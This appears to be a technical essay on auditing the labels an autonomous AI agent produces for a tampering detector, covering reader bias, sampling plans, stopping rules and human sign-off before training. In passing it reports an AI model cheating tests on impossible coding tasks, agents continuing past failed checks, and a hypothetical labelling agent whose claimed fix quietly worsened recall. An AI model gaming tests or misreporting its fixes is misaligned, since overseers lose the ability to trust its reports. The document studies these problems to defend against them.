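*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a suggested label changes people's judgement. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five online workers read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three workers chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the screen.

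Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%, even when the workers knew that the list came from an AI. Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels against each group's majority labels. The average F1 score was 0.47 out of 1 against the unassisted group and 0.79 against the group that saw the plain list.

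The people running such a study would have had little warning. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident than those who didn't, and failed about as many comprehension checks. They were also no faster, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

The effect on the company's audit would probably be smaller. Many of the excerpts had no clearly correct label, and even unassisted workers often disagreed, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would resist suggestions better. But anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, makes an audit's result too favourable because the reader accepts wrong labels. If anchoring lowered the share of errors caught from 90% to 50%, a true error rate of 15% would appear as 7.5% instead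 of 13.5%.

Judging before seeing the label prevents anchoring, but it also hides the labelling agent's reasons, which may point to a command that the reader overlooked. The reader can record a verdict first, then open the label and reasons, and record any revision separately. The first verdicts give the error rate without anchoring, and the revisions show how often the agent's reasons changed the verdict.

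### Rare cases among clean records

Even a reader who judges blind may miss tampering among the unflagged records because it is so rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Tampering is as rare as that among the company's unflagged records, so if the reader also missed 30% of it, the three cases found would imply about 690 unflagged cases in the file instead of 480.

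Some of these misses come from haste, which an auditor can avoid. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them reverse their previous answer. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% among people who couldn't reverse an answer. Among those who could, the rates were 4% and 10%, a difference that could be chance. People had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. Their searches took less than three seconds on average, whereas an auditor may spend three minutes on a record and can go back to it.

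Experts who read more slowly can still miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 cancer-free cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Readers missed 30% of the cancers during that work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a later session where half of the cases were positive. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. None of these experiments involved reading records of coding agents. The fourfold increase in the laboratory is probably too pessimistic for an unhurried audit, but the mammography result is a good reason not to assume that the reader catches everything.

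The rarest kinds of target may be the hardest to find. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Tampering through a configuration file could be one of these very rare targets.

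Shuffling the flagged and unflagged records together hides the machine's labels and also makes tampering less rare for the reader. About 85 of the 400 records in the audit (21%) show tampering, compared with 1% of the unflagged records alone. But most of the extra cases would be the obvious ones that the labelling agent had already found, and seeing them may not help the reader find the others. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar approach using letters on a screen. When they added trials with known targets and told people afterwards where the target was, people found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. When there were two kinds of target, people improved at finding each one roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the added trials.

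An auditor who plants known cases should therefore include unusual ones, such as tests disabled in a configuration file. Planted cases also give an estimate of $s$, provided the auditor leaves them out of the error count. Like the errors planted to test model checkers, they cover only the kinds of mistake someone has thought of. A small set also gives only a rough measure of how many errors a reader catches. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used a qualification task to select crowdworkers, then used 12 texts annotated by the researchers as a control. A set of that size can expose a careless reader, but someone who catches 10 of 12 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 52% to 98%.

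Other remedies have done worse in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list forced delays, split displays and live feedback on areas not yet looked at, none of which removed the effect. Having two people search has had mixed results, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### Two readers and Cohen's kappa

A second reader could also show how consistently people apply the definition by judging the company's 400 records without seeing the machine labels or the first reader's verdicts.

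| Records | Both say tampering | Only first reader does | Only second reader does | Both say clean | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 80 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 96.0% | 0.86 |
| 300 unflagged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 295 | 98.7% | 0.33 |
| All 400 | 81 | 4 | 4 | 311 | 98.0% | 0.94 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

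$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Each reader sees tampering in 1% of the unflagged records. If they chose those records at random, they would agree on "tampering" for 0.01% of records and on "clean" for 98.01%, so $p_e$ is 98.02%. The observed agreement of 98.67% is barely higher, and kappa is 0.65/1.98, or 0.33. They agree on only one of the five records that either of them thinks the labelling agent missed. A report that gave only the overall kappa of 0.94 would hide this disagreement, because that figure comes mostly from the obvious cases among the flagged records.

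The readers should settle the eight disputed records by going back to the source and the definition. They should record both original verdicts, the final one and the reason for it, so that a third person can see whether the readers followed the evidence or deferred to the more senior of them. Suppose they uphold the first reader's two unflagged cases and reject the second reader's two. The second reader then caught one of three known cases, which is a warning about that reader's $s$, though three cases are far too few to estimate it. Readers can also share a blind spot, as models can, and settling disputes won't reveal a case that both missed, so they should re-read some of the records on which they agreed.

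High agreement can result from a shared error. Two readers who both count tidying up as tampering would agree perfectly about those 250 records and be wrong about nearly all of them. Showing readers suggested labels can also raise agreement. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the five workers unanimously applied 8% of GPT-4's proposed labels when working unaided, and 38% when the interface had highlighted them.

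### Why human agreement does not validate machine labels

Even if people agree and are right, a machine may apply the same definition differently. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined this in social science in *Large Language Model Hacking*. By "LLM hacking" they mean reaching a wrong research conclusion, even by accident, because of how someone set up the model that labelled the data. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks, such as identifying a text's political stance. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's, once with human labels and again with each set of machine labels. They counted a machine result as wrong if it differed from the human result in statistical significance or direction.

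Baumann and colleagues found that machine labels led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This error rate is the average of the rates for hypotheses where the human labels showed an effect and for those where they did not. It had no significant correlation with agreement among the human annotators. On one task, even a model with an F1 score of 0.93 had a 50% error rate, because a few mislabeled items concentrated in one of the groups being compared can reverse a result.

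Baumann and colleagues had removed items on which annotators disagreed, which weakens the evidence from the missing correlation between human agreement and the risk of wrong conclusions. Many tasks had a perfect agreement score, so there was little variation with which to detect a correlation. Agreement might have predicted the risk better before this filtering. Still, the study shows that the risk can be high even when human agreement is near-perfect, so agreement can't be used as proof that machine labels are valid. The strongest models in the study date from GPT-4o's generation, so the 31% figure probably overstates the risk with current models.

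Baumann and colleagues also compared ways of using a small number of human labels. With 100 human labels and no machine ones, researchers would have found an effect where none existed about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. However, they would have missed more real effects with small human samples, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. The comparison also favours people, because Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as the truth and so could not count human mistakes.

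### Experts and unclear definitions

In the study by Kasner and colleagues, skilled crowdworkers marking faults in generated text made errors about as often as language models did. If the readers in an audit are no better than the labeller, the company can't learn much about which of them is wrong when they disagree. A reader has to understand the code, for example, to judge whether deleting a test hid a fault in it. Experts make better judgements but can still be wrong. The mammography readers were specialists, and the three experts who reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified passed at least 82 that OpenAI later judged to be flawed.

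When competent readers still disagree after correcting obvious slips, the definition is probably at fault. To test for this, Xu and colleagues propose having two new readers, who took no part in setting the reference labels, label a small sample using the same instructions the model received. These readers have relevant expertise and no time limit, which reduces mistakes from ignorance or fatigue. If they also disagree with the reference labels, the task is likely to be ambiguous.

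Xu and colleagues then divide the model's errors between the model and the task. If $M$ is the model's rate for one type of error and $H$ is the new readers' rate, they attribute $MH/(M+H)$ to the task. With rates of 20% and 10%, that is 6.7 percentage points of the model's 20. This division is an assumption rather than a measurement. If people and the model erred equally often, the formula would attribute half of the model's errors to the task, but the human result could equally be read as evidence that the task caused all of them.

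The company can use the test without this formula. If new readers repeatedly split over whether a failed attempt counts as tampering, more careful reading will not settle the question. Someone has to decide, write the answer into the definition and relabel the affected records. A majority vote would give each record a label but leave the rule unclear for the other 49,600. The stopping rules should address whether an unsettled definition halts the whole project.

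### Errors selected to escape the reader

Anchoring and rarity would affect a reader whoever had made the labels. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute on AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe, argues that training a model to win human approval creates a further problem. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so it discourages the mistakes they notice but not the ones they consistently miss. The remaining mistakes are then concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

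The same selection could occur in labelling without any training, because the company repairs the faults its reader finds. Suppose 10% of the labels have an obvious fault, which the reader catches 95% of the time, and another 5% have a subtle one, which the reader catches 20% of the time. The reader never rejects a correct label. The true error rate is 15%, the observed rate is 10.5%, and the reader catches 70% of the errors. The company then fixes nine-tenths of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones. The true rate falls to 6%, but the observed rate falls to 1.95%, because the reader catches only about a third of the remaining errors. If the company still assumes that the reader catches 70%, it will estimate a true rate of about 2.8%, less than half the actual rate.

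This arithmetic shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in practice. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment. They cite examples of misbehaviour, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of cases when the coding task was impossible. Because people detected that behaviour, it is evidence that trained models make serious errors, not that the errors are becoming harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

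A test needs correct answers that the reviewers cannot see. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. For labelling, non-experts could audit a set of records and revise the labeller's instructions over several rounds, while experts keep a hidden set of settled labels. The experimenters would calculate the non-experts' $s$ after each round. A steady decline would support the argument, and a stable $s$ alongside a falling true error rate would count against it. Because $s$ might also fall if easy errors disappear first, a second group should improve its labeller without feedback from reviewers, for instance by switching to a stronger model.

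The argument matters little for a fixed rule that nobody has adjusted in response to readers, but more for a labelling agent whose instructions change after every audit. After each round of repairs, the company should measure $s$ again with newly planted cases, preferably using a reader whose earlier corrections did not shape the labels.

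## When the result of an audit should stop the project

In the company's first audit, 18 of the 100 flagged records turned out not to be tampering. A manager with a deadline could call 82% precision good enough to train on, while a more cautious colleague could call it unusable. They cannot settle the disagreement from the count, because nobody decided beforehand which result would count as a failure. The company can decide this by writing a stopping rule, a condition under which the pipeline halts, before anyone reads the sample.

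### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Klie and colleagues take such a rule from acceptance sampling, the industrial method of judging a batch of goods from a sample. The company first chooses an acceptable error rate $p_a$, at or below which it wants to train, and an unacceptable rate $p_r$, at or above which it wants to stop. It then chooses the risk $\alpha$ of rejecting a batch whose error rate is exactly $p_a$, and the risk $\beta$ of accepting one whose error rate is exactly $p_r$. The range between the two rates is the indifference zone, where the company would tolerate either decision.

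A sampling plan consists of a sample size $n$ and the largest number of errors $c$ that still passes. It has to satisfy

$$P(X \le c;\, p_a, n) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad P(X \le c;\, p_r, n) \le \beta,$$

where $X$ is the number of errors in the sample. The first condition limits how large the sample can be for a given $c$, and the second limits how small it can be. To find the cheapest plan, start with $c = 0$ and raise it by one until some sample size meets both conditions.

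Suppose the company can accept 5% wrong flags but not 15%, and sets $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%. With $c = 6$, the second condition requires at least 68 labels, but a good batch would then fail 5.3% of the time, which is just over the limit. With $c = 7$, 77 labels are enough. The company rejects the batch at the eighth error, a good batch fails 3.8% of the time, and a bad one passes 9.3% of the time. (A slightly larger sample of 79 also works, with risks of 4.4% and 7.9%.)

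| True error rate | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 15% | 9% |
| 18% | 2% |

The reader can stop at the eighth error because later records can't change the decision. If 18% of the flags are wrong, the eighth error comes on average near the 44th record, so the company could have decided after reading less than half of the 100 flagged records.

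The plan is a rule for passing or failing a batch, and it does not estimate the error rate. A batch with seven errors in 77 passes, although the Clopper–Pearson interval for that result reaches almost 18%. A $\beta$ of 10% also does not mean that a batch that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If four in five of the agent's batches had 15% errors and the rest had 5%, about 28% of the batches that passed would have 15% errors.

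The rule also becomes weaker if the company draws a new sample each time an unchanged batch fails. A batch with 15% errors then has a 25% chance of passing within three attempts. Missed errors have a larger effect. If the reader misses 30% of them, a true error rate of 15% looks like 10.5%, and the batch passes on a single attempt 43% of the time instead of 9%.

The unflagged records need a separate plan, because a 5% limit is too loose where only about 1% of the labels are wrong. If the acceptable rate is 0.5% and the unacceptable rate is 2%, the company needs to check about 460 records to keep the same risks, and it stops at the sixth missed case.

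Many projects use a simpler rule without stating its risks. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated video, inspected a random 20% of each batch of human annotations and sent the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10% of the inspected annotations were wrong. The protection such a rule gives depends on the batch size. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 100 passes 38% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 only about 2%.

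### Deciding after every label

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a decision after each label. The reader keeps a running score, which starts at zero. For the company's values, each error adds $\ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10$, and each correct label subtracts $\ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11$. The company stops the project if the score reaches

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \ln 18 = 2.89$$

and accepts the batch if it falls to

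$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = -2.25.$$

Twenty-one correct labels in a row are enough to accept, and three errors among the first six records are enough to stop.

According to *ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to language-model reasoning, no other test with the same two risks needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is one of the two chosen rates. Wald's approximations give an average of about 39 labels if 5% are wrong and 34 if 15% are wrong, roughly half of the 77 in the fixed plan. The actual averages are slightly higher because the score usually overshoots the limit.

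The sequential test can take much longer if the true error rate is in the indifference zone. Klie and colleagues recommend capping it at the size of the fixed plan, at which point the reader decides by the fixed plan's error count. They tried the methods on two datasets with known errors, setting the acceptable error rate at 1% and the unacceptable rate at 3%. For a collection of news sentences, 6.4% of which contained a labelling error, the sequential test needed 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for the fixed plan. For film reviews with 2.0% errors, in the middle of the indifference zone, it needed 627 without a cap and 462 with one, compared with 682 for the fixed plan.

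Wald's limits account for checking the data repeatedly. If an auditor instead calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each record and stops when it looks good, the interval no longer has 95% confidence. The share of errors when the audit stops is also a poor estimate of the true rate. For example, stopping after three errors in six records would give an estimate of 50%. A company that also wants an estimate has to keep reading until it reaches a sample size fixed in advance.

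The reader should not see the machine labels, and so cannot compare their own verdicts with them. A colleague or a short program can make each comparison and tell the reader when to stop.

### A real audit, slice by slice

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used stopping rules on a large training set. They needed thousands of proofs labelled correct or incorrect to train a model to judge whether a written mathematical proof is correct. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. Each slice of the data combined one source of problems, one way of prompting and one model.

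Before producing a whole slice, the team made a pilot from 5% of the slice's questions. People then checked proofs from the pilot in three cumulative rounds, aiming to check at least 30 per slice. The models' labels had to match the human labels for 75% of the proofs in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. The team discarded any slice that failed a round. It audited 30 slices and accepted 18.

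The audit saved most of the work of labeling by hand. It took less than 100 hours of human work, against an estimated 1,200 hours to label everything. That estimate is somewhat high, because at the paper's rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs, the 20,904 proofs in the final set would take about 1,050 hours, and the 15,076 model-generated ones among them about 750.

A result of 27 out of 30 just meets the final pass mark. Yang and colleagues calculate from this result, with 90% confidence, that the models and the human checkers agree on more than 79.1% of the slice. A slice that barely passes could therefore have about one wrong label in five. Most of the accepted slices have less evidence behind them, because only proofs with unanimous verdicts count towards agreement, and the accepted slices had between 15 and 28 of these. The slice with the fewest passed with 14 out of 15, for which the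 same calculation gives a bound of 76.4%.

The evidence is even thinner for some kinds of label. In one slice, GPT-5-mini had rephrased reference proofs of olympiad problems. The checkers confirmed all 21 of the "correct" labels they read, but the only "incorrect" label they read was wrong. The slice passed with 21 out of 22, and the final training set contains 75 "incorrect" labels from it. Separate pass marks for the two labels would have revealed how little evidence supported the "incorrect" ones.

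The accepted slices agreed with the human checkers 94.3% of the time on average, but this figure is probably too high because the team used the same proofs to select the slices and to measure their quality. Suppose that true agreement was 88% in all 30 slices and that people checked 25 proofs in each. About 12 slices would reach 90% by luck, and their average agreement would be 94.2%. The real slices differed far more than in this example, since the rejected ones averaged only 72%, so the real overstatement is likely to be smaller. A new sample from the accepted slices, drawn after the team had produced them in full, would give a fairer figure.

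The early rounds seem to have saved little reading, since people checked 22 to 30 proofs even in the slices that failed. In one such slice, the models and the people agreed on only 9 of 18 proofs. A sequential test with the company's limits would usually reject a slice like that within ten proofs.

The final training set has 27 combinations of source, method and model, although only 18 slices passed the audit. Eight of the 27 come from human sources, such as official solutions and students' marked work. The other 19 are model-made and consist of 17 of the 18 accepted slices and two that do not appear in the published audit results. Those two supplied 1,639 proofs, about 11% of the model-made data.

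Labels of this quality were still useful. The largest model judged 82.4% of the proofs in a human-labelled test set correctly, up from 72.5% before training. The experiment did not include a version with cleaner labels, so it does not show how much the remaining errors reduced accuracy.

### Where the pipeline should wait

An autonomous labelling project needs at least four decision points. At each one, the pipeline pauses until someone records a decision to proceed, repair or stop.

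| Decision point | What someone checks | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| After a pilot of a few hundred labels | 30 to 60 records, read in full | An unclear definition or a common fault |
| After bulk labelling | Random samples of flagged and unflagged records, by slice | Faults from sources or cases that the pilot did not include |
| Before training | Whether the training file is the audited file | Later filtering, merging or relabelling |
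| After any change to the labeller | A new sample of the new labels | Faults that the change introduced |

The check before training takes minutes if the file's hash has not changed. If the hash has changed, the old result may no longer apply, even if every remaining label is the same. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 correctly labelled near-duplicates from the company's 2,000 flagged records. The 300 wrong flags then make up 30% of the flagged group instead of 15%.

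A new model version, a revised prompt or a new definition counts as a change to the labeller. The agent may treat any of these as a minor improvement and not report it, so the pipeline should save the labeller's full configuration with each batch and pause whenever the configuration differs from the previous batch's.

A company with few hours for checking labels can use them early or late in the process. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (Chandramouli, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for early checks. It considers a process in which a model labels data, an annotator corrects the labels, and a reviewer checks the result. Suppose 15% of the model's labels are wrong, the annotator corrects 60% of the errors, and the reviewer catches half of the rest. Then 3% of the final labels are wrong. Adding a check that catches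 70% of the errors that reach it reduces this to 0.9%, whether the check comes before the annotator, between the annotator and the reviewer, or after the reviewer.

In this model, the timing of the check affects the final error rate only if the check works better at one stage than at another. Either way, an early check saves people from working on bad labels, although too many false alarms can cancel out the time saved.

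The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Chandramouli and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiment comparing early and late checks. They surveyed 47 papers on annotation quality from three major conferences and found that only two stated when the checking took place. They also read the documentation of six annotation platforms and found that none had a named setting for the timing of checks. Their evidence on cost comes from other fields. For example, they cite a finding that software defects cost four to five times as much to fix during testing as during design. They also discuss a study of 924 annotators in which better instructions improved labels more than extra checks did.

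In an autonomous pipeline, the expensive later step is usually a training run rather than a person's work. The case for early checks is probably at least as strong there, since the final evaluation may share the labeller's mistakes and so miss the fault. But an early check cannot find faults that arise only in bulk labelling. A short reading after the pilot and a full audit after bulk labelling cover both stages. If there is time for only one, the full audit is preferable because it checks the file used for training.

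### Reasons to stop besides the error rate

If most of the errors have a single cause, the work should stop even if the batch would pass. For *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on synthetic programming problems, people checked 150 tasks and found that 12.7% had wrong test labels. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tasks that did not specify a standard input and output, so their tests expected empty output. The team wrote a filter to remove such tasks before building the final training set. If the filter works as intended, the error rate falls to about 1%.

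Under the rule above, 12.7% is in the indifference zone, and a batch with that error rate would pass about 22% of the time. Stopping was right regardless of the rule's result, because the repair was easy and a model can learn an error that has a consistent cause. The company could add a condition that halts the pipeline after three errors with the same cause. The tidying error affects 12% of the flags, so an initial check of 30 records would trigger this condition 72% of the time.

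Another reason to stop is that the readers cannot apply the definition. Suppose they find 4 clear errors among the 77 flagged records and cannot agree on 6 others, all of which are failed attempts at tampering. The batch passes with 4 errors if failed attempts count as tampering and fails with 10 if they don't, so someone has to settle the definition before the audit can continue. If the disputed records wouldn't change the result, the company can act on it and settle the definition afterwards, provided it keeps those records out of training.

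The third reason to stop is that nobody can trace where the labels came from. Without a record of the source, prompt and model behind each label, an auditor cannot sample by slice, and nobody can target repairs at the labels that share a fault. Some examples may even be synthetic. *NORA* (2026), an agent for research on geographic data, pauses at nine points for a person to decide how to proceed, including one before any switch to synthetic data. The paper treats the origin of data as a matter for accountable human judgement.

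### Dropping one slice or stopping everything

If a fault is confined to one slice, the company can remove that slice and continue with the rest, as Yang and colleagues did 12 times. Removing the 250 flagged records from the tidying agent would leave 1,750 flags, of which 60 are wrong, and that error rate of 3.4% is below the company's acceptable rate.

This works only if the company can identify every record in the slice and the remaining records pass on their own. If the company finds the slice with the most errors in a sample, removes it, and recalculates the rate from the same sample, the result will look too good, for the same reason that 94.3% did. Yang and colleagues defined their slices before anyone read a proof. If the company finds its bad slice by reading, it needs a new sample of what remains.

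Removing the tidying records would also leave the detector with no examples of innocent test-file deletions, so it might flag such deletions in use. It would be better to relabel the 240 records as clean and keep them in the training set. Reading all 250 records takes about 13 hours at three minutes each.

*JABER* (2026) describes a system that handles records that remain doubtful one at a time. It can accept a record's current label, ask another person or model to inspect it, obtain a new label, or send the record for a final ruling. It updates its estimate after each inspection or new label and allows for the possibility that the reviewers share a bias. This could help repair a slice, but the pipeline still needs a rule for the whole batch.

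The whole project should stop if the cause of the fault is something every slice shares, such as the definition, the labelling prompt or the program that attaches labels to records. It should also stop if the same fault appears in several slices. It should stop if the test set has the fault too, because the company then has no reliable way to notice a bad model.

### What a delay costs

Stopping costs money, so a rule that always favours caution can cost more than it saves. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its labels are bad (15% wrong) and a 70% chance that they are good (5% wrong). Repairing the labels costs 8,000 dollars, including the delay. Reading 77 records at three minutes each costs about 385 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. If the company trains on bad labels, it still pays for the repair, plus an extra amount $L$ for the wasted run and its consequences.

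If the company trains immediately, its expected cost is $0.3\,(L + 8{,}000)$. With the fixed plan, it pays for the reading and for repairing bad labels. It also pays $L$ in the 9.3% of cases where bad labels pass, and it pays for needless repairs in the 3.8% of cases where good labels fail. The table compares the expected costs, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, for two values of $L$.

| Choice | Late discovery costs 60,000 dollars | Late discovery costs 1,000 dollars |
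|---|---|---|
| Train at once | 20,400 | 2,700 |
| Audit, then train or repair | 4,700 | 3,000 |
| Repair at once without an audit | 8,000 | 8,000 |

If customers will use the detector and a faulty one would take weeks to discover, the audit is clearly worth the delay. If the run is a small experiment that costs 1,000 dollars to discard, training immediately is cheaper. The two choices break even when $L$ is about 2,200 dollars. The 1,000-dollar figure assumes that the company would notice the failure, which requires test labels that do not repeat the agent's mistakes. Without such labels, the company may build a product on the faulty detector and lose more.

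Whether to audit first also depends on the cost of reading each record. In *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents on synthetic tasks, people audited 100 training examples of one type, and a single example could take more than an hour. Between 97% and 100% of the examples passed each criterion, so the audit mostly confirmed that the data was sound. At an hour per record, reading the company's 77 records would cost $7,700, and the expected cost of the audit in the expensive case would rise from $4,700 to about $12,000. Repairing everything at once would then be cheaper than auditing first, and a sequential test would cost about the same as repairing everything.

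The 30% in this example is a guess, and most companies will also have to guess before their first audit. Records of earlier audits of the same labeller would give a better figure. Even with a guess, the calculation can expose weak arguments for haste, because anyone who wants to skip the audit has to say how little would be lost by finding a problem late.

### Who may lift a halt

The agent that runs the pipeline should be able to halt it but not resume it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when their own results show that they should. It gave 13 models 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control, such as checking whether a measuring gauge is reliable before using its readings. In matched versions of a task, the data either met the condition for the next step or failed it. The agents chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should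 have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or taken another route.

Agents often took the wrong route even after working out correctly that the condition had failed. This happened in 201 of the 272 decisions where continuing was wrong and the agent had reported a correct value for the check. The scoring counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent never used the result. Experts who read a sample of the final reports judged that 47% (interval 31% to 61%) relied on invalid evidence at points where continuing was wrong.

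Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50% in cases where they should have stopped. An instruction to halt after the eighth error is therefore weak protection if the same agent can also start the training.

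A technical lock is more reliable, as long as it blocks something the next step needs. Peng and colleagues point out that access controls do not help when the agent already has the data for the forbidden step. The labelling agent already has its own labels, so the company should lock the training hardware or the credentials for it, and release them only after a named person records a decision.

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes such an arrangement for a laboratory instrument. At each checkpoint, the agent can accept a measurement, adjust the settings, retry a limited number of times, or pause the work and call the researcher. Paused work resumes only on the researcher's instruction. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), an engineer can approve, request changes or end the session at every boundary between stages.

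The person who lifts a halt should understand the definition, have the authority to delay the project, and preferably not have built the labeller. The record should include the file's hash, the reason for the halt, what changed, and evidence that the change worked, normally from a fresh sample. That person may also decide to train despite a failed audit, perhaps because the run is cheap. The record should then list this as an exception, and the rule should stay the same, because raising the limit after seeing the result turns the failure into a pass and makes the next audit meaningless.

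### Guiding the agent during the work

At decision points, a person inspects the work only after the agent has finished a stage. There is a good case for involving people earlier. While labelling 50,000 records, the agent makes many choices, such as how to treat failed attempts or whether to add a new source. A person could settle how to treat failed attempts in a few minutes when the question first arises, but if it only comes up in a later audit, the company may have to relabel every affected record.

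Reviewing only at the end also becomes harder as the work grows. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes an agent that worked alone on mathematical theorems for long periods. The volume of its output made progress hard to inspect or steer, and some apparent progress did not hold up under scrutiny. The paper calls for controlled comparisons of human steering and stopping rules to learn which produce reliable results.

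*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in the work of an agent that carries out research projects and writes papers about them. The levels ranged from no involvement to approval of every step, and two of them involved people only before or only after the experiments. Across ten machine-learning topics, the paper reports that help at a few important decisions consistently gave better results than either full autonomy or approval of every step. Ten topics is a small sample, and the study measured the quality of research papers rather than the accuracy of labels, but the result still suggests that more approvals do not always improve the work.

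The system can also pause when uncertain, and it learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it. This saves the researcher's attention, but it would not catch the tidying error if the agent confidently labelled every deleted test as tampering. The fixed decision points therefore have to remain, however confident the agent is.

Guiding the agent can also bias the audit. A person who has spent a week helping the agent interpret "tampering" is likely to share its interpretation and accept the labels that follow from it. Someone else should read the sample used to decide whether training goes ahead.

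## Why telling an agent about a problem does not establish the evidence

A reviewer at the invented company opens some of the flagged records and says many are ordinary test edits. In the first audit, 18 of 100 flags were wrong, which supports the reviewer's remark. Someone passes the complaint to the labelling agent, which replies that it has fixed the problem and now flags 1,300 records instead of 2,000. The manager wants to start training.

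The company now has four pieces of information about its labels and lacks a fifth.

| What the company has | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A suspicion: many flags look like ordinary test edits | Where to look, but not how many flags are wrong |
| A measured error rate: 18 of 100 random flags | Between 11% and 27% of the original 2,000 flags are wrong, if the reader judged them correctly |
| An instruction to the agent | What the company asked for |
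| The agent's report of a fix | What the agent claims to have done |
| A new measurement (still missing) | How often the new labels are wrong |

The reviewer's remark gives no error rate because the reviewer chose which records to open, perhaps picking ones that looked odd. The audit gives a rate, but only for the old file. The instruction doesn't show whether the agent followed, misunderstood or ignored it. The drop from 2,000 flags to 1,300 shows that the labels changed, but an agent could produce the same drop by removing 700 flags at random, which would leave the error rate unchanged.

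### What the fix removed

The company draws a new sample of 100 from the 1,300 remaining flags, and the reader finds 4 wrong. The 95% interval is 1% to 10%, entirely below the old interval, so the flags have become more precise. They would also pass the stopping rule for false positives.

The audit estimates for the whole file are less encouraging.

| Estimate | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
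| Flagged records | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Wrong flags | 360 | 52 |
| Tampering correctly flagged | 1,640 | 1,248 |
| Tampering left unflagged | 480 | 872 |
| Precision | 82% | 96% |
| Recall | 77% | 59% |
| Wrong labels in the whole file | 840 | 924 |

Of the 700 records that the agent dropped, about 308 were wrong flags and about 392 were real tampering. Suppose the agent had stopped flagging any record where a coding agent deleted a test file. That rule would clear agents that were only cleaning up after themselves, but it would also clear agents that deleted a test because their code failed it. The dataset would then contain more wrong labels than before, and a detector trained on it would learn to treat deleting a test as harmless.

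A sample of the new flags cannot reveal this, because the dropped records are no longer among them. A random sample of the unflagged records would probably miss it too, because there are now 48,700 of them and a sample of 300 would include only about four of the dropped ones. Reading 50 of the 700 dropped records would check this directly. About 28 would turn out to be tampering, which would show that the repair had failed.

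Reading a sample of the dropped records also gives a better estimate than subtracting one audit from another. The figure of 392 is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so the true count could easily be anywhere from 230 to 550. If 28 of 50 dropped records show tampering, the interval for all 700 is about 290 to 490. Reading 50 records takes two and a half hours at three minutes each.

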